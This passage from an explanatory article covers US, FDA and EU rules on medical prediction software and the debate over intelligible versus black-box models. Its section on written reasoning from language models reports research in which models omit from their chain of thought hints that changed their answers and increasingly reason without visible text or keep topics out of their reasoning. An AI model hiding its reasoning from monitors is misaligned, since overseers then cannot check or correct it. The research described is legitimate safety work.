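The American requirement works through the certification of record systems. ONC, the federal health technology office (recently also called ASTP/ONC), sets the standards, and hospitals need certified systems to take part in some Medicare programmes. Certified systems support care at more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

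In January 2024 ONC (2024) published a rule known as HTI-1, which revised the certification standards for decision-support software. Under HTI-1, a vendor that supplies a predictive tool with a certified system has to show users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a medical blog, summarises most of them. The main items are:

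- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- what it produces, such as a probability or a recommendation
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from, and whether its inputs include characteristics such as race, sex or age
- how the developer or others tested it, and how well it performed
- how the developer will monitor and update it

For some items, including testing on outside patients, a vendor may answer that it has no information. Vendors must also assess and manage the risks of these tools. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains that the duty applies to tools supplied as part of the certified system. A vendor therefore does not have to describe a model that the hospital built itself or bought elsewhere.

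These items would have helped with some of the earlier failures. A vendor whose care-programme score predicted spending would have had to disclose that. But HTI-1 does not require the formula, a full list of inputs or an account of how the training patients were treated. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, and a vendor could complete all 31 items without mentioning that use. A pneumonia model with the asthma pattern could also have had a complete and accurate card.

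### Why ONC dropped the requirement

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the model cards, and it released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so the HTI-1 requirements are still in force in early December. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that HTI-5 removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven. The original proposal would have removed 34. ONC kept the criterion for decision support but deleted the parts on source attributes and risk management.

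ONC's main argument was that hardly anyone read the cards. When it proposed the change, it said it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one, or that the cards had led any hospital to drop a poor model or test a model on its own patients. In 2024 it had forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from sepsis care alone, because it expected better-informed hospitals to choose more sensitive models. Vendors had told ONC that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. They also complained that other companies with similar products did not face the same requirements.

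This is weak evidence that the cards were useless. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove it, and a hospital that rejects a model after reading its card has little reason to publish its decision. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some said the cards' real readers were the committees that buy and monitor software. Committee use is a better argument for the cards than bedside use. Clinicians in the experiments with biased models had trouble using explanations while assessing a patient, whereas a committee can compare a model's target and test population with its own needs before anyone relies on a score. But supporters of the cards could not cite a documented benefit either.

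The cost is also hard to judge. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports savings of $108.1 million a year, which ONC values at $1.55 billion in perpetuity at a 7% discount rate. Those figures cover the whole rule, most of which is unrelated to predictive models. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system vendors, welcomed several of the changes.

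From 28 December, a hospital that wants these facts will have to ask for them in its purchase contract. A large health system can probably insist on them, but a small hospital already tied to one vendor has less bargaining power.

A separate federal rule forbids hospitals from discriminating through decision-support tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs. The care-programme software did not use race, so a hospital that searched only for such inputs would have missed it.

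### The exemption for advice a clinician can review

ONC argued that the safety of algorithms is partly a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. But Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions in the statute, all of which the software must meet:

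1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

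Image models do not meet the first condition, so a program that looks for pneumonia on X-rays or melanoma in photographs is a device no matter how well its maker explains it. A readmission score based on past diagnoses and routine vital signs from separate check-ups could meet the condition, because such vital signs do not normally count as a "pattern".

The third condition has caused more argument. In 2022 guidance, FDA interpreted it to exclude software that gave a risk score for a specific disease or supported an urgent decision. Under that interpretation, a sepsis alarm was a device. The guidance drew criticism, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes, and FDA replaced it in January 2026.

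The new guidance more clearly permits software to give a single recommendation instead of a list of options, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The law firm Hooper Lundy says FDA will not enforce device requirements on some software that offers only one clinically appropriate option. It remains unclear how the guidance applies to urgent alerts. FDA will now consider both the urgency of the decision and the degree of automation when it applies the fourth condition, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. A nurse with minutes to act may have no time to review anything. The guidance is not binding, so companies and courts can read the statute differently.

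According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling meet the fourth condition by stating the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and by describing in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A company could disclose all of this about a neural network that nobody can interpret, so these disclosures may not be enough for a doctor to check why one patient scored high.

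The condition also depends on what the maker intends, so a company does not have to show experimentally that doctors who review the basis of its advice reject bad advice. In the experiments on explanations, doctors often failed to reject it. Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to rely on tests with the intended users instead of on explanations, but this exemption can let a company avoid FDA review of its evidence by making the basis of its advice available.

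### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act also classes some uses, including emergency triage and health insurance pricing, as high-risk whether or not the software is a medical device.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 to allow more time for compliance. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

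| Type of system | Medical example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | Emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product | Software that diagnoses disease from X-rays | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Once these duties apply, a provider will have to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people and its training data. The Act does not require an intelligible model, and the provider must supply information that helps explain the output only where applicable.

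The Act's rules on human oversight go further than anything in HTI-1. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The Act names automation bias as something these people must be able to keep in mind. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are sensible, but the evidence on automation bias gives little reason to think that awareness alone will prevent it. A hospital that trains every radiologist about the danger would still need to measure how often they accept wrong advice.

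European device law governs medical software, including its safety and clinical evidence. From August 2028, companies may also have to comply with the AI Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* explains that machinery makers won an exemption from direct application of the Act, but medical device makers did not. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* says the European Commission may limit the Act's application where device law already contains similar requirements. The final duties for a diagnostic program could therefore be narrower than the Act's text suggests.

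### Incomplete documents and unreported errors

Voluntary disclosure before HTI-1 left large gaps. In 2022 Jonathan Lu and others at Stanford compared Epic's documentation for 12 models with 15 published reporting guidelines. The guidelines together listed 220 different items, and the typical document included 39% of those that applied. No single guideline lists all 220, so a document could reasonably fall short of 100%, but a hospital relying on this documentation would still have had many unanswered questions.

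In ONC's survey for 2024, most hospitals with predictive models said they had checked at least some of them for accuracy, but the survey does not show how good those checks were or whether the hospitals acted on the results. The best-documented case of a hospital finding a serious weakness is still Michigan's test of the Epic sepsis model. Epic released a better version the following year, well before the model-card requirement began. Hospitals can learn from disclosures what to test, but in this case the important facts came from the test.

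Reports of harm are another possible source of information. Device makers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions linked to their products, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. David Lyell and others analysed 266 such reports about devices that use machine learning and found that most concerned problems with the data the device received. These reporting requirements don't cover software that qualifies for the decision-support exemption.

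Even where reporting is compulsory, people can only report errors they recognise. Epic's first model failed to flag 1,709 sepsis patients at Michigan. To staff, each patient would have seemed to have a vague illness that became clearer later, and there was no alert to complain about. Incident reports are more likely to reveal a program that crashes or measures the wrong patient than one that underestimates risk.

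Regulators can also collect figures on decisions directly. Medicare is running a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic reports that Medicare, without announcing it, sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

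In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the figure to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not, or 58%. This is not necessarily an error rate, since a cautious program may be designed to pass doubtful requests to a person. But many approvals depended on the human review, and no model card could have revealed that in advance.

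### Trade secrets

Companies have a reasonable claim to keep some details private, because a competitor could copy a published formula and a full list of inputs might reveal costly development work. But disclosing the facts that would have mattered most in earlier cases would not help a rival build a better program. These include the fact that one program predicts spending, and that the developers of another counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. Hospitals can also test a program whose formula is secret, provided that they can store the scores and the contract lets them publish the results.

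Secrecy is harder to defend when a score affects a decision that a patient may want to contest, because the patient needs to know that the score exists and what it was.

### What patients are told

Neither HTI-1 nor the FDA exemption gives patients a right to see their scores. Some state laws require notice. Since September 2025, for example, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell patients that they use it. Such a notice does not have to include the score or the reasons for it.

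The AI Act will give some patients further rights to information. Organisations that use the stand-alone systems listed in the Act to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that they are doing so. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role. These provisions do not cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, such as a program that reads X-rays.

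The best-known American dispute over a score that patients did not see concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care, for instance in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. The program came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owned. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. Both patients had private Medicare plans from UnitedHealth.

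The families allege that UnitedHealth used estimates from the nH Predict program to stop paying for care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. They also allege that employees refused to show patients and doctors the program's reports, calling them proprietary. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. It says the program is a guide for planning care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

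The most quoted number in the case, a 90% error rate, is also an allegation. It is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those 18 denials were wrong, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among appeals can't be used to estimate how many of the 9,980 unappealed denials were wrong. The low appeal rate is also troubling, because patients who do not know that a program estimated their length of stay have one less reason to question the decision.

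A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, had denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. This finding does not establish that nH Predict caused the increase. Earlier in 2024, Medicare officials had told insurers that they may use an algorithm to assist with coverage decisions but may not end a patient's care based on a predicted length of stay alone.

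In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, to proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and had not mentioned AI there. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the judge did not decide whether the program had replaced the judgement of those staff.

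## Should medicine require intelligible models?

Neither the expiring American rule nor the AI Act requires companies to sell models that people can understand. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the law could sometimes require this. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that developers should build intelligible models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Her critics reply that medicine should require proof that a model works, whether or not anyone can understand it.

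### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that if a post hoc explanation matched a black box perfectly, a hospital could throw away the black box and use the explanation. Any explanation simpler than its model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it misdescribes the model for the other 10%, and a doctor cannot tell which patients those are. Even an explanation that matched every output might use different features from the model.

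This logic applies best to explanations that imitate a model, whereas Shapley values and heat maps measure something about the model. Rudin would call many such methods "summaries of predictions", and she points out how much heat maps leave out. In one of her examples, a heat map of the evidence that a photograph shows a husky looks essentially the same as one for a flute in the same photograph.

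She also objects to complexity itself. COMPAS, a formula for predicting reoffending, has more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of completed forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). With six inputs, the figure would be about 6%.

The case for intelligible models would be weak if black boxes were far more accurate. Rudin argues that an intelligible model may be about as accurate, because many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call the collection of nearly-best models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Suppose the best possible model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 patients and a hospital would accept 105. The set then includes every model that misclassifies at most 105. One might use urea and another creatinine, since both rise when the kidneys fail, and one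 might split age at 65 and another at 70. The more substitutions the data allow, the larger the set and the more likely it is to contain a short formula.

Rudin and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a large set of similarly accurate models is more likely to include intelligible ones. An accurate intelligible model is therefore likely but not guaranteed when the set is large, and developers may not know how large the set is until they have searched it. The Pittsburgh pneumonia project fits the argument well, since its eight very different models had almost the same error rates.

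Having many good models also limits what anyone can learn from reading one. Two readable models with the same accuracy can explain the same patients' risks differently, just as one of the additive models of reoffending showed a strong effect of race and another showed none. Having a choice of models is useful for safety, though. Developers can usually remove a term that affects few patients with almost no loss of overall accuracy, so they can often find a nearly-best model without the dangerous pattern.

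Rudin adds that being able to read a model can help people make it more accurate. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by seeing what a model was doing, correcting the data and training again. Caruana's pneumonia curves similarly exposed the odd coding of heart rate.

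Rudin and colleagues conclude that people making high-stakes decisions should use intelligible models where possible, but they make exceptions. For example, a program that outlines the chambers of the heart probably does not need to be intelligible, because a doctor can see whether the outline is right. They also say that an intelligible model need not create trust, since reading it may give people good reason to distrust it.

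### A seizure score in hospital use

Their example of an intelligible model in intensive care is 2HELPS2B, which scores a patient's risk of seizures that cause no visible convulsions. Doctors find these seizures with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Long recordings are expensive, so hospitals want to know which patients need one. Rudin co-wrote the paper that introduced the score, *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017).

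| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A seizure in the past, or a recent suspected one | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of those patterns | 1 |
| A repeating pattern (with one exception) faster than two per second | 1 |
| Very brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may themselves be seizures | 2 |

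A program called RiskSLIM chose the items and the points. It searches directly among scores with whole-number points and penalises each extra item. Fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights is easier, but rounding can ruin the model. Weights of 5.3 and 6.1 become 5 and 6, while many weights near 0.3 all become 0, although together they may have mattered.

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck et al., 2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres, 471 of whom had a seizure during monitoring.

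| Score | Predicted risk | Patients who had a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 93% |

The predicted risks match a formula in which the log-odds of a seizure equal the score minus 3. The AUC was 0.80. The average calibration error was 4.0 percentage points, within the researchers' limit of 5, although the confidence interval extended to 6.2. The predicted risks were slightly too low at every score from 1 upwards.

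The 2HELPS2B seizure risk score seems to have lost little accuracy by being simple. In patients with acute brain injuries, *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients* reports an AUC of 0.81 for the score and 0.84 for all the EEG and clinical factors combined, a difference that was not statistically significant.

But 2HELPS2B relies on a specialist to read the EEG and decide whether it contains spikes or repeating patterns. The score only adds up those findings. Its success shows that calculating the risk can be simple once a person has turned the raw signal into named findings.

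In January 2025, three Texas hospitals added the score and the recommended length of monitoring to their EEG reports. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, aimed to cut monitoring of low-risk patients by 30% and reported a cut of 22.5%. That figure matches the fall in the monthly average from 28 hours in December to 21.7 in February. When all six months of the study are included, the average fell from about 27 hours to 22.6, or 16%. The study had no comparison group.

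The doctors only partly followed the score. For patients with a score of 0, the recommended recording time was one hour, but the average was 16.4 hours. Some of the longest recordings were of patients with brain injury after cardiac arrest, for whom doctors often use an EEG to judge the chance of recovery. The 2020 test had excluded patients monitored for that purpose. Because the score's contents are public, a doctor can see that it leaves out sedation and allow for that. Rudin claims this as another advantage of readable models.

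The study is weaker evidence of safety. None of the 101 low-risk patients had a seizure while monitored, but the researchers had removed everyone who did. It is more useful to know that all 18 adults they removed for that reason had scored above 2. Even this result looks too good, because about 16 of the 101 should have had a seizure according to the published risks. The Texas patients may have been less prone to seizures than the earlier ones, staff may have scored them differently, or shorter recordings may have missed some seizures.

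### The case for testing instead

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case against requiring intelligible models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Doctors use these drugs because experience and trials have shown their effects. London argues that medicine should treat algorithms the same way, by demanding evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific task.

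In *Believing in black boxes*, McCoy, Brenna and colleagues (2022) point out that evidence-based medicine gives little weight to reasoning from mechanisms, because plausible mechanisms have often misled doctors. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived a heart attack because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that predicted death. A trial then found that more patients died with the drugs than without them. McCoy and colleagues add that doctors cannot fully explain their own judgements either. In their view, explainability is valuable only if it leads to something else, such as better performance or justified trust.

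Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that reliability can justify that trust. People can reasonably believe the output of a reliable process, even if nobody can follow its steps. Signs of reliability include careful testing, stable results when conditions change, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. Even when an output is reliable, they think the doctor still has to decide whether acting on it is right for the patient.

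The asthma rule supports part of this argument, because the Pittsburgh doctors' explanation of the pattern was a plausible guess. A reviewer who edits a curve because it looks wrong relies on the kind of reasoning that failed with the heart drugs.

But a model's reliability depends on the question it is used to answer. More tests on hospital patients would have made the Pittsburgh neural network look more trustworthy without showing who could safely stay at home. London's demand for evidence on a specific task would solve this problem only if the evidence showed what happens when doctors act on the model's estimates. For aspirin and lithium, that kind of evidence comes from giving people the drug and observing the results. Most models in hospitals have been tested only for accuracy, so applying London's standard strictly would exclude a lot of software now in use.

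### The patients an average can hide

A trial of a black-box model can also show a benefit on average while one group of patients does worse. Suppose a trial assigns 10,000 pneumonia patients to usual care and 10,000 to care guided by a model, with 500 asthma patients in each arm. The model helps most patients but leads doctors to send some with asthma home.

| | Deaths with usual care | Deaths with the model |
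|---|---|---|
| 500 patients with asthma | 20 (4.0%) | 40 (8.0%) |
| 9,500 other patients | 285 (3.0%) | 209 (2.2%) |
| All 10,000 | 305 (3.1%) | 249 (2.5%) |

The trial would report 56 fewer deaths, and a regulator might approve the model. Deaths among patients with asthma would have doubled.

Anyone who compared the asthma patients in the two groups would see this, but they would have to know to look. With 46 features there are at least 46 possible comparisons, and even if the model affected every subgroup equally, two or three of them would probably look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Statisticians therefore distrust subgroups that researchers pick out after seeing the results. If the researchers could read the model, they would see that asthma lowers the predicted risk and could name asthma patients in advance as a subgroup to check.

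Defenders of testing can answer that drugs raise the same problem, and that medicine handles it by planning subgroup analyses and watching for harm after approval. Finding harm this way can be slow. Only a later reanalysis showed that the early mammogram software may have worsened the best readers' work.

Reading a model and testing it therefore work better together than either side's slogans suggest. The model's curves can show which patients to worry about, and a trial can then test whether the worry is justified.

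### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

The answer depends on the type of data, and Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age and past strokes. Rudin and colleagues cite a review by Christodoulou and others (2019), which compared logistic regression with machine learning in 71 studies of clinical prediction. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. Machine learning appeared to do better only in the comparisons with a high risk of bias. The 2015 pneumonia results also support Rudin's claim, since the readable GA2M had a slightly higher AUC than the black boxes.

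Newer results fit her argument less well. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. To make a prediction, it processes the whole table of past cases along with the new one, and nobody can follow the calculation. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the best rival methods tuned for four hours. Many clinical datasets are that small. However, the test tables came from many fields, and the average result does not show how large the gap would be for a particular group of patients.

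Franklin (the proposed Medicare payment model) and version 2 of Epic's sepsis model also did better than the formulas they were meant to replace. But those formulas were older and simpler, so neither result shows how well a modern intelligible model could do.

Rudin objects to this type of comparison as unfair, for example when readable models are judged by a decision-tree method from 1984 and the competitor is a deep network from 2018. The choice of method affects both the size and the accuracy of the tree. On a standard puzzle dataset, the 1984 method produced a tree with 16 leaves that was right on 69% of test cases. A modern program that searches for the best small tree found one with nine leaves that was right on 73%.

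Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage for images, but argue that developers can make these networks partly readable without losing accuracy. One design compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and shows the user both. The concept models for knee X-rays, which were about as accurate as an ordinary network, support the claim for one task. Both designs still rely on a network to interpret the image. A doctor can check that two patches look alike but cannot tell why the network scored them as alike, and the reason could be grain produced by the scanner.

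Intelligible and black-box models are even harder to compare on free text. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, trained a language model on doctors' notes from a New York hospital system and had it predict events such as readmission and death. Its AUCs were about 5% to 15% higher than those of traditional models, but those models used tabular data, so the gain combines the benefit of the notes with any benefit of a black box. To separate the two, researchers would have to extract named facts from the same notes and train an intelligible model on them.

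In a practical design, a language model could fill in a form from the clinical notes, recording for example whether the patient has asthma or lives alone, and a readable formula could add up the entries. The first step would remain a black box, but a nurse could check each entry against the notes. Specialists already work this way when they read an EEG and then fill in 2HELPS2B.

### Written reasoning from language models

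A current language model can also write out its reasoning before giving an answer. This may seem to solve the problem of unintelligible models, since a doctor can read a plain English explanation of why a patient is at high risk.

However, a network of billions of numbers produces the text the doctor reads, so the model is not intelligible in the sense that a points score is. Unlike a heat map, the written reasoning comes before the answer, so its steps can be part of how the model reaches that answer, as a student's working can be. Experiments are needed to determine whether they are in a given case.

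In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and picked out the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, both now old models. A model that estimated pneumonia risk could similarly write a sensible explanation about age, blood pressure and oxygen without mentioning that asthma had lowered its estimate.

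Most research since then has concerned safety monitoring, in which a person or program reads an AI system's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) offered some reassurance, because a model that cannot easily control what it writes cannot easily keep something out of the text.

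That reassurance has weakened. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that by September safety researchers were warning that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. On 2 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

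The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports results from the institute's tests in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

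The trend will probably continue. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's models in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* and found that better pretraining makes models better at reasoning without writing out the steps. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, can give the model more control over what it writes. They expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

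These tests covered mathematics problems, not medical predictions. Still, a doctor estimates the risk from a case of pneumonia in minutes. If a model can solve problems that take a student 40 minutes, and do so without printing any working, it may well be able to estimate that risk without relying on the words it prints. As models improve, there is less reason to treat those words as a record of how they reached the estimate.

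The text can still be useful. A doctor can check each stated fact against the chart, and the radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues did better with step-by-step reasoning. A developer can change "asthma" to "no asthma" in a set of records and rerun the model. If the estimates change but the reasoning never mentions asthma, the reasoning is incomplete. This test finds only patterns that somebody already suspects.

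### What a law could require

Rudin offers two possible rules. The stricter one would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an intelligible model performed equally well. The milder one would require a company that introduced a black box to report how accurate intelligible methods were on the same task.

The stricter rule depends on what "equally well" means. A regulator could read the brain-injury results for 2HELPS2B as a tie, because the difference was not statistically significant, or as a loss of about three correctly ordered pairs in every 100. Small studies can easily miss a real difference, so the makers of intelligible models that compete with a black box would have an incentive to run them. A regulator could avoid this by setting the largest acceptable loss in advance and requiring a study big enough to detect it, as drug regulators do when a company claims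 that its drug is no worse than an existing one.

Rudin admits that building an intelligible model takes expertise and effort, and that a company has little to gain from a formula its customers could copy. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She accepts that requiring intelligible models too broadly could drive companies away from areas where machine learning might help.

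The milder rule is easier to defend for risk scores based on tabular data. Training an additive model on records a company has already prepared takes little work, and a hospital could then see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing that model. A company might build the additive model poorly because it competes with the company's own product, but outsiders could criticise the published result. If the accuracies are close, the hospital has good reason to buy the model that its staff can inspect and correct.

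A ban on black-box models would have greater drawbacks for images and free text. It could exclude the mammography software that helped Swedish radiologists find more cancers, and no intelligible substitute has proven value. London's standard suits such tools better, provided that regulators name in advance the groups most likely to be harmed and require trials that measure patient outcomes.

Either rule would also have to specify the outcome used to compare the models, because a readable formula trained to predict spending would have the same bias as the care-programme software.
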